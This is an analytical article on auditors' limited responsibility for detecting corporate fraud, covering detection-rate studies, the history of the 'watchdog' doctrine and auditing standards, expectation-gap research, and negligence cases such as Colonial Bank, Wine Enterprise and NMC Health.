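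New auditors might also have been too strict. A firm taking over from Andersen could blame any correction on its predecessor, so it had a reason to insist on changing debatable figures that another auditor would have accepted. Some of the 168 corrected accounts may therefore reflect a different judgment rather than a hidden misstatement, which would make the normal detection rate look lower than it is.

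The researchers also ran a placebo test, comparing the same two groups in 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded. The groups' rates of detected misconduct no longer differed significantly, which suggests that Andersen's clients were not permanently more prone to fraud.

The 33 percent covers frauds exposed by anyone, including journalists and employees. If a third of all frauds came to light and auditors exposed 7 percent of those, then auditors publicly exposed about 2 percent of all frauds. Under the broader definitions above, their share rises to 7 percent, or to about 10 percent excluding cases that had little to do with accounting. These estimates are crude because they combine studies with different definitions, and they are minimums because they leave out whatever auditors corrected quietly.

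### Can experienced auditors tell when a chief executive is lying?

A fraud can also go undetected because the auditor believes a dishonest manager. Psychologists have found that most people do little better than chance at spotting lies, and experienced police officers and judges rarely do better. Auditors might be better at it, since they deal with the same managers year after year.

*Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (Hobson, Mayew and colleagues, 2017) tested 31 auditors with an average of 24 years' experience, most of them current or retired partners or directors. Each judged four excerpts from conference calls in which chief executives answered financial analysts' questions. The researchers drew the excerpts at random from ten companies. Five of these companies later corrected the accounts under discussion and faced a fraud finding, a regulator's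 investigation or a shareholder lawsuit. The auditors knew that half of the ten were fraud companies.

The auditors did better than chance on the honest companies but not on the fraudulent ones. The researchers think this is because auditors learn from experience to avoid false alarms. One of the researchers, Mark Peecher, told the University of Illinois that new auditors "tend to see fraud where it doesn't exist." Accusing an honest client is embarrassing and expensive, and other experiments have found that supervisors give lower ratings to staff who investigate a suspicion. Missing a fraud usually has no immediate consequences for the auditor.

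Some of the auditors first read a short instruction explaining that lying often makes people uncomfortable and that this can show in how they speak. These auditors did better than chance on the fraudulent companies too. They were also better at picking out the sentences that concerned the fraud, which would help an auditor decide which account to test. Peecher said that the instruction helps only people with experience, and that others still do no better than chance.

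This is encouraging, but 124 judgments about ten companies is a small experiment, and the results could depend on how those five executives talked. Real fraud is also much rarer than one company in two. Suppose instructed auditors judged 65 percent of both honest and fraudulent companies correctly, and 2 percent of companies were fraudulent. In 1,000 companies, they would suspect 13 of the 20 frauds and 343 of the 980 honest companies. Fewer than 4 percent of the companies they suspected would be fraudulent. An auditor could reasonably use such a suspicion to choose where to test more, but not to accuse anyone.

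Auditors do not rely only on how managers sound, but Hobson and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which fewer than half of the audit partners found a fraud that researchers had planted in written case materials. The partners had the evidence in front of them, so neither a lack of access nor forgery by an absent manager can explain the result.

### Inherent limits or poor work

The Andersen data give a rough idea of how many missed frauds could have been found. Intense scrutiny exposed about three frauds for every one that normal scrutiny exposed. If Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies, then for each fraud that normal scrutiny exposed, it missed at least two that people could find by looking harder. This holds even if intense scrutiny also missed some frauds.

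The auditors who missed these frauds did not necessarily do poor work. Cost is one of the accepted limits of an audit, and the new auditors had an unusual reason to spend more. Searching every company as thoroughly every year might cost more than it saved. Journalists and short sellers also found some of these frauds, which an auditor with an ordinary budget might not have found. An unknown number of other frauds went undetected despite the intense scrutiny, and some of those were presumably impossible to find.

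The experiments are more direct evidence that auditors' judgement falls short. If a short instruction, which takes almost no time or money, helps an auditor recognise a fraud, the earlier failure had little to do with time, money or forged documents. Peregrine is a similar case, because comparing two numbers would have exposed the fraud. Neither the experiments nor Peregrine shows how common such failures are.

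Regulators' inspections don't measure how often audits find fraud. Inspectors read auditors' files to check whether the auditor did the required work and had enough evidence, not whether the accounts were right. Inspectors also tend to choose riskier audits. A high failure rate would therefore show that poor work is common among the audits they chose, but not how many frauds those audits missed.

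The evidence does not show what percentage of missed frauds resulted from the inherent limits of an audit rather than poor work, but it does suggest that auditors should not assume a missed fraud was impossible to find. Most of the evidence on large companies comes from before or around the start of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on audits and company controls, so detection may have improved since. A better test would be to pick companies with clean opinions at random and pay a second firm to audit them again with a much larger budget.

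## How the wording of the limit changed, and whether readers understand it

Nearly every change in auditors' responsibility for detecting fraud followed a scandal or a court case. Victorian auditors saw looking for fraud as one of their main jobs. The profession began to play this down in the early twentieth century, and after 1939 American auditors were telling clients not to rely on an ordinary audit to detect fraud. Since the 1970s, standard-setters have given most of the duty back to auditors in the form of reasonable assurance.

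### The watchdog

Lawrence Dicksee's *Auditing* (1892), a leading British manual, said the purpose of an audit was to detect fraud, technical errors and errors of principle. But Dicksee noted that accountants disagreed about exactly what they were responsible for. *Lessons of auditors' responsibilities* (Chandler, 1996) explains that this was partly because judges had decided so few cases about auditors. Two decisions of the English Court of Appeal soon seemed to settle the question.

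The first case, in 1895, concerned the London and General Bank. Its auditors had warned the directors privately that many of the bank's loans were poorly secured, but they approved a balance sheet for the shareholders that showed £487,000 of these debts at full value. In the judgment, reprinted in *Accountants' Legal Responsibility*, the court held one auditor liable for a dividend that the bank could not properly pay. It also ruled that an auditor is not an insurer and needs only to use reasonable care and skill.

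The second decision, in 1896, concerned the Kingston Cotton Mill. The mill's manager had overstated its stock of cotton and yarn at the end of every year from 1890 to 1893 to make the company look prosperous. The auditors copied the stock's value from a journal that he had signed and noted in the balance sheet that it was "as per manager's certificate". They checked that his summary agreed with the detailed lists in the same journal but did not test the lists. The mill paid dividends based on these balance sheets, and its liquidator tried to recover the money from the auditors.

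The trial judge sided with the liquidator because other books recorded how much cotton the mill bought and how much yarn it sold. Suppose the mill began a year with 100,000 pounds of yarn, bought 1,000,000 pounds of cotton, lost 20 to 25 percent of that as waste, and sold 700,000 pounds of yarn. It should have had 150,000 to 200,000 pounds left. If the journal showed 400,000, the auditors could have seen from the books alone that the figure was wrong.

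The Court of Appeal accepted that such a comparison would have exposed the fraud, but cleared the auditors. Lord Justice Lindley thought that auditors with no reason for suspicion could rely on a manager whom everybody trusted, and he objected to requiring an auditor to be suspicious as well as careful. Lord Justice Lopes called the auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", which is probably the best-known line in the auditing literature. Chandler (1998) found in *Exploring the pedigree of the watchdog metaphor* that Lopes was developing a phrase already in common use.

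Lopes added that an auditor who finds something suspicious must "probe it to the bottom". He also defended the limit by arguing that judges should not make auditors' duties too onerous, because the work was responsible and laborious and the pay was moderate.

The court's reasoning is somewhat circular, because it excused the auditors from comparing the books on the ground that they were not suspicious, when the comparison would have made them so. The old rule that let auditors accept documents as genuine had the same weakness. Lindley also saw no conflict between the manager's interest and his duty, whereas an auditor today would treat a manager's wish to make the company look prosperous as a common motive for false reporting.

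In *Irish Woollen Co. v. Tyson* (1900), somebody at the company had hidden its debts by holding back suppliers' invoices and entering them in a later period. The Irish Court of Appeal held the auditor responsible because the company had paid him for monthly checks and the ledger contained grounds for suspicion. Lord Justice Holmes would have expected any auditor to compare the ledger with suppliers' statements, but all except one of the accountants who testified said that auditors did this only when something had aroused suspicion. He therefore would not have called the omission negligent in an ordinary audit. Judging auditors by common practice is a weak standard if the whole profession skips a useful test.

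The Supreme Court of Canada later applied Lopes's test to auditors who had missed a cashier's thefts for nearly six years. It held that they did not have to compare the bank's daily deposit slips with the cash book, because nobody suspected the cashier. Lindley had said that an auditor could not reasonably accept a cashier's own figures without further inquiry, so the decision seems to have taken the watchdog rule further than he did.

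### McKesson & Robbins and the disclaimer

American auditors were already losing interest in detecting fraud. Robert Montgomery, who wrote the leading American auditing manual, told readers in the 1910s that detecting fraud had become a minor objective and the main one was to establish a company's financial condition and earnings. Companies had grown too large for anyone to check every entry, and bankers and investors wanted to know whether the accounts as a whole were reliable. Quick's (2020) review of the academic research, *The audit expectation gap*, describes the same shift from discovering theft to judging whether accounts were fair.

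In 1938 the president of McKesson & Robbins, a large drug company, was exposed as Philip Musica, a convicted swindler living under a false name. He and his brothers had faked a trade in crude drugs, and about $19 million of the company's $87 million of assets did not exist. The auditors, Price Waterhouse, had examined plenty of paperwork produced by the conspirators, but had not inspected the stock or written to the supposed customers, because normal practice did not require it.

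The American accountants' institute responded to the scandal in 1939 by making both steps standard. But over the next two decades it also narrowed auditors' responsibility for detecting theft, stating officially that an ordinary audit was not designed to disclose it and could not be relied on to do so.

The institute argued that the work needed to discover every fraud would be prohibitively expensive. This is a good reason not to promise to find every fraud, but it does not explain why an auditor could not promise to look for frauds as large as Musica's, which came to $19 million, more than a fifth of the company's assets. The disclaimer made little distinction between a fraud of that size and a clerk's theft of $50.

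Auditors also had a practical reason to put their limits in writing, which was that clients did not know the profession's vocabulary. The city of Flint, Michigan, asked for a "complete audit" of its books for 1931–32, and the auditor missed thefts of tax payments by the city treasurer. The treasurer had altered the tax rolls in a different ink. In court, accountants argued over whether the contract meant a cash audit, a balance sheet audit or a detailed audit. According to the judgment in *Accountants' Legal Responsibility*, the judge replied that the officials who wrote the contract had never heard of these terms, so the words had their everyday meaning. Accountants who wanted a narrower meaning should write it into the contract. (He found the auditor careless on any reading.)

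### The return to reasonable assurance

In *The Philosophy of Auditing* (1961), the American professors Robert Mautz and Hussein Sharaf tried to set out the assumptions on which auditing rests. One of these "postulates" was that the accounts and other information submitted to the auditor are free from collusive and other unusual irregularities. They argued that without this assumption, an auditor would have to extend the work almost without limit. They meant it to hold only until evidence contradicted it.

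Collusion produces evidence that looks genuine. An auditor who presumes that nobody has colluded will not plan tests for collusion, and will see no reason in the forged documents to drop the presumption. The postulate describes how auditors kept their work affordable, but it is a poor guide to how often managers and outsiders collude.

The disclaimer came under pressure in 1973, when Equity Funding, an American financial company, turned out to have invented thousands of life insurance policies. The next year the AICPA set up a commission on auditors' responsibilities, led by Manuel Cohen, a former chairman of the SEC. In its 1978 report, the commission concluded that there was a gap between what the public expected of auditors and what auditors delivered, that the public's expectations were mostly reasonable, and that most of the change had to come from auditors. It wanted audits to give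 reasonable assurance that material fraud had not affected the accounts.

The AICPA had begun to change its rules before the commission finished, and it has rewritten them several times since:

| US standard | What it asked of auditors | Background |
|---|---|---|
| SAS 16 (1977) | Plan to search for material errors and irregularities, within the inherent limits of an audit | Equity Funding; the Cohen Commission's work |
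| SAS 53 (1988) | Design the audit to give reasonable assurance of detecting them | Company failures and a national commission on fraudulent reporting |
| SAS 82 (1997) | Specifically assess the risk of material misstatement due to fraud | Continued criticism after the collapse of many savings banks |
| SAS 99 (2002) | Discuss as a team how fraud could happen, and presume a fraud risk in revenue | A review of audit quality, then Enron and WorldCom |

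The change from SAS 16 to SAS 53 was probably the most important. SAS 16 required auditors to search for material misstatements, which they could claim to have done even if they searched badly. SAS 53 required reasonable assurance of detection, which is more demanding because the tests have to be good enough to find most material misstatements. It also replaced the presumption of honesty with neutrality, so auditors were to assume neither that managers were dishonest nor that their honesty was beyond question.

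SAS 82 used the plain word "fraud" instead of "irregularities", the usual term in earlier standards. The text on the PCAOB's website still has a reluctant tone. Its first paragraph gives the auditor's duty, its second stresses that management is responsible for preventing and detecting fraud, and its tenth says that the auditor can obtain "only reasonable assurance". The IAASB today describes the same level of confidence as "high, but not absolute", which would probably give readers a rather different impression.

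### The 2025 redraft

The international standard used to describe the auditor's duty and the limits of an audit in a single paragraph. After corporate failures and fraud cases that, in the IAASB's words, had "eroded trust in financial reporting", the board separated the two descriptions. In ISA 240 (Revised), the duty comes in paragraph 2, ahead of management's responsibility, and the limits come in paragraphs 9 to 11. IAASB staff explain that the board wanted to describe the duty without language that readers might take as reducing it. The board also added a statement that the higher risk of missing fraud does not diminish the auditor's responsibility.

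The draft drew 89 responses, most supportive. But some commenters said that putting the auditor first might suggest that auditors, rather than managers, had the main responsibility for preventing fraud. Others wanted more emphasis on the limits, especially on matters beyond the auditor's control. A few wanted the standard to say that auditors are not responsible for detecting fraud, and pointed out that paragraph 2 never makes them responsible for it.

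The board kept its order and declined to list any further limits. It correctly replied that the duty to detect fraud is already part of reasonable assurance. An auditor who must be highly confident that the accounts contain no material fraud must be able to find any that exists.

However, the same logic is harder to apply to well-hidden fraud. In the earlier worked example of 10,000 audits, a clean opinion was good evidence against crude fraud but hardly any against fraud hidden by forgery. If that example is roughly right, an auditor could claim to have searched effectively for crude fraud but not for forgery. The standard requires the same level of assurance for both and addresses the difference only in its paragraphs on limits.

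According to the IAASB, the redraft does not change the auditor's responsibilities. Its main audience is auditors, inspectors and judges, since few shareholders read auditing standards. The reordering might still matter to an inspector deciding whether an auditor used the limits as an excuse, but nobody can tell yet because the standard has not come into force.

Shareholders see the audit report, which for listed companies describes "key audit matters", the issues that needed the most attention in the audit. The board's draft required auditors to say so if none of these matters related to fraud. Commenters objected that readers might take this as a sign that the company was free of fraud, and the board dropped the requirement. It kept a rule that auditors must use a subheading to flag any key matter that relates to fraud. The Netherlands already requires auditors to report on fraud, and according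 to the staff paper some of the Dutch reports contain boilerplate, stock wording that would fit any company.

### What readers expect

The objection to the "nothing to report" sentence was that it might widen the expectation gap. Carl Liggio, a lawyer for the accounting profession, introduced the term in 1974 for the difference between the performance that auditors envisage and the performance that readers envisage. Brenda Porter, an accounting researcher in New Zealand, gave a more useful definition in 1993. Quick summarises it as the gap between what society expects of auditors and what it thinks they deliver. It has three parts, which the example of the company with $20 million in the bank can illustrate:

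| Part of the gap | Example | Share in Porter's New Zealand survey |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable expectations | A reader expects the auditor to catch a clerk who took $300 | 34% |
| Deficient standards | The rules let the auditor accept the finance director's copy of a bank statement, when a reader could reasonably want more | 50% |
| Deficient performance | The auditor lets the client choose where to send the bank's confirmation letter | 16% |

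A disclaimer that explains the limits of an audit can correct only unreasonable expectations. If Porter's figures are right, an explanation that every reader understood would have closed about a third of the gap in New Zealand, and the rest would have needed better rules or better auditors. A 2017 survey in Libya found almost the same split. However, Porter and a colleague later found that unreasonable expectations were the largest part of the gap in Britain, so a good explanation might achieve more there.

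The three parts depend on a judgment about which expectations are reasonable, and that judgment changes over time. In 1896 the Court of Appeal thought it unreasonable to expect auditors to take stock, but American auditors have had to observe companies' stock counts since 1939. Some expectations now considered unreasonable may also become rules. *Closing the expectation gap*, a report from the global accountancy body ACCA, allows for this by dividing the gap into a knowledge gap, a performance gap and an "evolution" gap, which covers ways audits need to change.

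Quick's review of 88 articles found that surveys identify an expectation gap most often on the subject of fraud. In a 1994 survey of American investors by Marc Epstein and Marshall Geiger, 47 percent wanted absolute assurance that accounts were free of material errors, and 71 percent wanted it for fraud, the kind of misstatement auditors are most likely to miss. The survey shows strong demand for protection from fraud, but it is weaker evidence that investors misunderstood what they were getting, because someone can want absolute assurance while knowing that an audit does not provide it.

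In other surveys, which asked about beliefs more directly, American judges expected auditors to search actively for fraud, and bankers and investors in several countries thought auditors had more responsibility for it than auditors thought they had. In a German survey published in 2014, most respondents, who included investors and journalists, disagreed that auditors had to identify every fraud, but the public did not know what level of assurance an audit gave. Auditors were not completely familiar with reasonable assurance either, so readers of their reports probably learn little from the term.

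Porter and her colleagues also compared Britain and New Zealand using a list of 55 duties that auditors have or might have. The gap was nearly 40 percent wider in New Zealand. In Britain it had narrowed over time. The researchers attributed this to public debate about auditing and stricter monitoring of auditors. Their explanation is plausible, but the two countries differ in many ways, and the survey could not separate the effect of better-informed readers from that of better audits.

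Quick warns that much of this literature appeared in minor journals and that survey respondents can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find. Finding that auditors and other people disagree about auditors' duties is also not very informative in itself, since members of most professions probably see their duties differently than their customers do.

### Whether explanations help

Starting in the late 1980s, auditing boards lengthened the audit report to explain what auditors do. The IAASB's reporting standard now requires the report to state that reasonable assurance does not guarantee that an audit will detect every material misstatement. The report must also state that fraud is harder to detect than error because it may involve collusion or forgery. Researchers have tested whether this kind of wording changes what readers believe.

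The most direct test is *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (2012), by Gold, Gronewold and Pott. German auditors and users of accounts read a summary of a company's accounts with either the full audit report, including the explanations required by the international standard, or only the opinion. When questioned, auditors and users largely agreed about managers' responsibilities and the reliability of the accounts, but they disagreed strongly about the auditor's responsibilities, and the explanations did not narrow the gap. A related paper, Gold, Gronewold and Pott's *Financial Statement Users' Perceptions of the IAASB's ISA 700 Unqualified Auditor's Report*, used the same design in Germany and the Netherlands, with financial analysts as experienced users and students as inexperienced ones.

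Other studies, which Quick summarises, had mixed results:

| Study | Readers | Effect of a longer or reworded report |
|---|---|---|
| Hatherly and colleagues, 1991 | British MBA students | Changed readers' views, but raised expectations about matters the report did not mention |
| Monroe and Woodliff, 1994 | Australian auditors, directors, shareholders and others | Removed some differences and created new ones |
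| Innes and colleagues, 1997 | British auditors and MBA students | Narrowed the gap, though some views moved further from the auditors' |
| Leung and Chau, 2001 | Hong Kong bankers and auditors | Narrowed differences on points the report covered, but might widen the gap in the long run |
| Litjens and colleagues, 2015 | Dutch bankers, preparers of accounts and auditors | Limited, and different for each group |

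The 1991 study described its result as a halo effect, in which a fuller and more careful report seemed to make readers think better of the audit in general. This is the most worrying result for anyone who writes disclaimers, because a paragraph that admits a weakness can increase trust in matters it leaves out. For example, a report that explained the risk of forged documents might leave readers more confident about the company's warranty estimates.

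Explanations may have done so little in the 2012 experiment partly because of how researchers measure the gap between users' and auditors' views. If users rated the auditor's responsibility for fraud at 7 out of 10 and auditors rated it at 4, and the explanation moved users to 6 and auditors to 3, the gap would still be 3 points even though readers had learned something. A small sample can also hide a modest effect. But a weak result is also plausible because the text is the same for every company. A reader who has seen it once learns nothing from it the second time, and many readers probably skip it.

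The standard text also gives no figure for the risk that an audit misses fraud. It says that fraud is harder to detect than error, but not whether auditors miss one material fraud in ten or nine in ten. Auditors do not know the figure themselves, so the text could not honestly include one. Without it, even an investor who reads the paragraph carefully cannot tell how much less to pay for the shares to allow for undetected fraud.

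Teaching has worked better. Irish students who took a course or module in auditing understood auditors' duties much better afterwards. American students who took one changed some of their views but still differed from professional auditors. In Bangladesh, a course reduced the gap, though lessons about accounting scandals gave some students unreasonable expectations. Quick thinks education is promising but notes that nobody can teach auditing to millions of shareholders. These studies also measure success by agreement with auditors, but a student who finishes the course thinking auditors should do more may have understood it well.

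Key audit matters differ from company to company, so researchers hoped they would work better than standard paragraphs. According to Quick, studies often fail to find that investors make significant use of them. Some readers may mistake them for reservations about the accounts.

### Whom the disclaimer serves

If the wording teaches readers so little, auditors may want it mainly to protect themselves. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting professor Michael Power argued more broadly that outsiders can hardly judge how well an audit works, so audits often produce comfort more reliably than knowledge. On this view, auditors benefit when the public believes they catch fraud, while their official statements play down that job. When a fraud comes to light, critics blame a particular firm and governments ask for more auditing, so the value of auditing itself goes unquestioned.

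The history gives this some support. After McKesson & Robbins, the American institute's statements disclaimed responsibility for finding thefts while its members went on selling audits to clients who worried about theft. Where national rules allow, auditors can also leave the description of their responsibilities out of the report and refer readers to a website, which someone whose main aim was to warn shareholders would not choose to do.

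Defenders of disclaimers can reasonably reply that a warning can both inform readers and protect its author, as the leaflet in a box of medicine does. If auditors said nothing about forgery and collusion, more readers would presumably assume that a clean opinion rules them out, and the Flint judge held accountants to the everyday meanings of their words for this reason. Protecting auditors can also help readers indirectly, because auditors who had to pay for every fraud they missed would charge much more or refuse risky clients. Lopes made roughly this argument in 1896.

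The defence is weaker when the profession relies on disclaimers instead of improving audits. Quick describes explaining the auditor's role to the public as the "defensive" response to the gap, and changing what auditors do as the "constructive" one. Auditors can do both, but the defensive response is cheaper for them, and Porter's figures suggest that it does not address most of the gap in some countries.

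Sir Donald Brydon, a former chairman of the London Stock Exchange Group, reviewed British auditing for the government after the construction company Carillion collapsed. He reported in December 2019 that the rules on fraud were confusing, and recommended that they state plainly that auditors should endeavour to detect material fraud in all reasonable ways. He also wanted directors to report each year on what they had done to prevent and detect fraud, and auditors to tell shareholders what they had done to check. The FRC's fraud standard of May 2021 followed his review and restated the auditor's duty more clearly.

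Brydon's wording could well raise expectations further, because many readers would remember "detect material fraud" and forget "in all reasonable ways". This is the main objection to it. But after a century of qualifications, readers still expect auditors to look for fraud, so avoiding the word "detect" seems to have achieved little.

His proposal that auditors describe their work is more promising than another general warning, because it could tell shareholders something about their own company. A report might say that the auditor confirmed the $20 million directly with the bank but relied on the company's own records for sales to overseas customers. But auditors have little reason to be so frank. If the overseas sales turned out to be false, that sentence would become evidence against them, whereas a standard paragraph about forgery and collusion carries no such risk. This may be one reason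 fraud reporting turns into boilerplate even where the rules call for detail.

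## What the limit protects auditors from in court

A company that loses money to a fraud can sue the auditor who missed it, but it has to prove that the auditor's work was careless. Judges ask whether the auditor did what a reasonably competent auditor would have done at the time, and today they decide this mainly by looking at auditing standards. The Court of Appeal applied a similar test in 1896 when it cleared the Kingston Cotton Mill's auditors. In the example of the $20 million bank account, the test protects the auditor who got a false reply from a corrupt bank employee, but not the one who accepted a photocopied statement, even if it was a good forgery.

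Even careless auditors often pay little or nothing, because a claimant must also show that it has the right to sue and that the carelessness caused its loss. The auditor can also argue that the company was itself guilty of the fraud or was partly to blame for the loss.

### What a claim has to get past

Auditors owe a duty of care to few people. In the leading English case, *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Caparo had bought a company called Fidelity and complained that its audited accounts overstated its profits. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that auditors owe no general duty to people who buy shares, including existing shareholders who buy more. The High Court's judgment in *The Wine Enterprise Investment Scheme Limited (In Liquidation) v Crowe UK LLP* (2026) quotes Lord Oliver's reasons. He thought Parliament required audits to protect the company from undetected errors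 or possibly wrongdoing, and to give shareholders reliable information for voting collectively on the directors, but not to help people choose investments.

Most people who read an audit report cannot sue over it in England. A pension fund that lost £10 million on a company's shares normally has no claim against the auditor. The claim belongs to the company, and if the company has collapsed, a liquidator or administrator sues in its name and pays creditors before shareholders. There is a narrow exception. Hogan Lovells' *Causation, statutory architecture, and the limits of auditor liability* (2026) describes a Hong Kong case in which the court, following Caparo, said that an auditor could owe a duty to one shareholder only if the auditor knew about the particular transaction and knew that the shareholder would see the information and very likely rely on it.

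The claimant must then show how a better audit would have reduced the loss. Suppose the finance director had stolen $9 million before the auditor signed the report and stole another $6 million afterwards. A proper audit could not have prevented the earlier theft, so the claim is worth at most $6 million, plus whatever part of the $9 million the company could have recovered by acting sooner.

The auditor may also argue that the company cannot sue over a fraud it committed itself. American lawyers call this defence *in pari delicto*, Latin for "in equal fault". The defence depends on whether the law treats the managers' fraud as the company's own. In *Stone & Rolls* (2009), the House of Lords rejected a company's claim against its auditors because the fraudster alone had owned and controlled it. Later English judges have read that decision narrowly.

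Finally, a judge can reduce the damages if the company was partly to blame. If the directors had ignored obvious signs that the finance director was stealing, and the judge put a quarter of the blame on the company, it would recover $4.5 million of the $15 million it lost.

### Colonial Bank

Colonial Bank's largest customer was Taylor, Bean & Whitaker (TBW), a mortgage lender. Executives at both firms took part in a fraud of about $2 billion, in which Colonial funded TBW against mortgages, many of which were worthless, belonged to someone else or did not exist. PwC gave Colonial's parent company clean opinions for years, according to CFO magazine. When Colonial failed in August 2009, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, took it over as receiver and later sued PwC.

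Legal Newsline reports that PwC argued that auditors are not insurers, and that under the standards even a "properly planned and performed" audit may miss fraud. Colonial looked like a good case for this defence. According to an article on the website of Bartlit Beck, PwC's trial lawyers, the fraud was also missed by the firm running Colonial's internal audits, another firm that carried out a forensic audit, and state and federal regulators.

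Judge Barbara Rothstein nevertheless found PwC negligent in December 2017. She concluded that it had not designed its audits for 2003 to 2005 and 2008 to detect fraud, and had not gathered enough evidence to sign its reports, according to Accounting Today's *PwC ordered to pay $625M in damages over bank's audit*. ACCA (2018) notes that she reached this view even though Colonial's staff had misled the auditors. The sentence PwC relied on covers only properly planned audits, so it did not help PwC once the judge found that its audits had not been properly planned. The failures of the other firms and the regulators are also weaker evidence than they seem, because those firms and regulators could have been careless too. Crowe, an American firm that had worked on Colonial's internal audits, paid the FDIC $60 million to settle, according to Compliance Week.

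The collusion did defeat the parent company's claim. The judge found that many employees besides the fraudsters had obstructed the audits. According to Accounting Today's *PwC ruled negligent in Colonial Bank auditing case*, she applied *in pari delicto*; Alabama's Hinkle rule, which bars claims that depend on the claimant's own illegal act; and the audit interference rule, under which a client that obstructs its auditor cannot blame the auditor for the result.

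A receiver normally "stands in the shoes" of the failed company, so these rules should have stopped the FDIC too. But Business Alabama's *Who's Accountable for Bank Fraud?* explains that Judge Rothstein had ruled earlier that PwC could not use Colonial's part in the fraud as a defense against the FDIC, and thought Alabama's Supreme Court would agree. *Potential Auditor Liability in the Wake of Colonial Bancgroup*, by the lawyers Deitch and Skibell, describes this as a departure from the usual rule and the law as unsettled. There is a good reason not to hold Colonial's guilt against the FDIC, which had committed no fraud and had to cover depositors' losses. But most of the parent company's shareholders were presumably innocent too, and they got nothing from PwC.

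In July 2018 the judge awarded the FDIC $625 million. PwC said it would appeal because Colonial's employees had interfered with its work. The two sides settled for $335 million in March 2019, according to the FDIC (2019), so no appeals court decided whether the FDIC deserved its exemption. One of the FDIC's directors voted against the settlement because PwC had not admitted liability in writing.

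### The Wine Enterprise Investment Scheme

The Wine Enterprise Investment Scheme raised about £4.2 million between 2012 and 2016 by selling shares to people who wanted to invest in wine and get tax relief. When its two directors wound it up in January 2020, one of them signed a statement showing £4,515,339 in the bank, but the liquidators found £6.50.

Much of the cash was supposedly on deposit with Lilliput Holdings, a Bermudan company. The auditor, Crowe UK, relied on deposit certificates and balance sheets supplied by one of the wine company's directors. Crowe learned in 2016 that he was also a director of Lilliput. The only other director was his sister, and Lilliput did not have a bank account.

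This resembles the photocopied bank statement described earlier. Crowe admitted that it should have sought evidence independent of the directors. The judge, Richard Spearman, thought that "quite limited and basic enquiries" would have exposed the arrangement, and he found breaches of duty across the seven years of audits. The liquidators had valued the claim at £3.35 million to £8.42 million, depending on the year.

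Crowe's best argument was about causation. An auditor who finds a fraud reports it to the company, but the only people running this company were the directors who had committed the fraud, so telling them would have prevented nothing. The liquidators therefore had to show that the shareholders would have learned of the fraud and acted in time to save the money.

The claimants argued that Crowe should have written to the shareholders directly. The judge refused to let them add this argument so late, and held that it would have failed anyway, because neither Caparo nor the Companies Act 2006 creates such a duty. The international auditing standards mention communicating with a higher authority, such as a shareholders' meeting, but Hogan Lovells reports that the judge read this as allowing auditors to do so, not requiring it. He also worried about the cost of writing to thousands of shareholders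 in a large company, and about data protection.

Resigning might have done little to help. An auditor who resigns over something shareholders should know must send the company a statement of reasons, which the company must pass on to them. The judge called it "unreal" to think that dishonest directors would circulate a letter accusing them of fraud. Crowe would also have sent a copy to the public register at Companies House, but the liquidators had no evidence of when any shareholder would have looked there. The shareholders who testified said they would have contacted one of the directors, which would have warned him. Shareholders had not reacted when the audited accounts named Lilliput as the holder of large sums, even after the accounts disclosed its link to a director.

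The law has an awkward gap when fraudsters run the whole company. Shareholders depend on the auditor most in these cases, yet a careless auditor has a strong defence because nobody honest was in charge to receive a warning.

The judge did accept that the shareholders might have saved some of the wine, which was worth £4.375 million in late 2017. When a loss depends on what other people would have done, an English court can award the value of the lost chance. A 10 percent chance of saving £1 million, for example, is worth £100,000. The judge valued the company's lost chance at £285,000, about 6.5 percent of the value of the wine. He subtracted about £7,000 in selling costs and £73,944 that the company had already received, which left roughly £204,000. He halved that for the company's share of the blame, leaving £101,965.95 plus interest.

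The liquidators objected to the halving. The shareholders were innocent, and catching dishonest directors was the "very thing" they needed an auditor for. The judge replied that the claim belonged to the company, and English law counts the directors' dishonesty as the company's fault when dividing the blame. He was inclined to weigh dishonesty more heavily than negligence, and described Crowe as also a victim of the fraud. He settled on 50 percent to mark the seriousness of Crowe's failure, and because its lawyers had not seriously argued for more. Earlier reductions varied widely:

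| Case | Whom the company sued | Reduction for the company's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Barings | Auditors who missed a trader's losses | 50%, rising to 80% for some periods |
| Singularis | A financial firm that paid out money on fraudulent instructions | 25% |
| AssetCo | Grant Thornton, which admitted serious audit failures | 25% to 35% for most losses, 100% for dividends |
| Wine Enterprise | Crowe | 50% |

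The AssetCo judge made smaller reductions to damages for most losses because he considered Grant Thornton's breaches "flagrant". The seriousness of an auditor's breaches therefore affects both whether damages are awarded and how much.

The company had turned down a £3.175 million offer from Crowe. Browne Jacobson's *Auditor negligence and causation* reports that the judge ordered the company to pay 85 percent of Crowe's legal costs from the date the offer expired, and called the result a "Pyrrhic victory". He refused both sides permission to appeal, according to Solicitors Journal's *Court refuses permission to appeal in Wine Enterprise Investment Scheme v Crowe*, though the liquidators can still ask a higher court for it. In another recent English case, *Ickenham v Tiffin Green*, the auditor admitted breaching auditing standards but paid no damages, as Henschen and Cannon explain in *Breach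 is just the beginning*.

### NMC Health

NMC Health ran hospitals in the United Arab Emirates and belonged to the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. It collapsed in 2020, after the short seller Muddy Waters questioned its finances and more than $4 billion of hidden debt came to light. EY had given it clean audit opinions for 2012 to 2018. NMC's administrators sued EY for £1.94 billion plus interest, and the trial in London ran from May to October 2025.

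NMC withdrew its claim in January 2026, before the judge had ruled, and the parties settled without EY admitting liability, according to The National's *NMC Health withdraws £2bn UK lawsuit against EY* (2026). NDTV Profit's *EY Pays Over 100 Million Pounds to Settle NMC Health Legal Claim* gives the settlement amount as £105.5 million.

A judgment might have clarified how sophisticated a fraud must be before a competent auditor can miss it. EY said NMC's own senior staff had hidden the fraud from it. NMC's lawyers told the court that a provisional report by the FRC, the British audit regulator, had found "a complete lack of professional skepticism" in EY's 2018 audit, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Slammed EY's NMC Audit in Early Report, Lawyers Say* (2025). In November 2026 an Abu Dhabi court found that NMC's founder had knowingly taken part in an eight-year fraud, Paul (2026)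 reports in *Abu Dhabi court finds NMC Health founder Dr BR Shetty liable*. The ruling supports EY's claim that insiders deceived it, but EY could have been both deceived and careless, as PwC was at Colonial.

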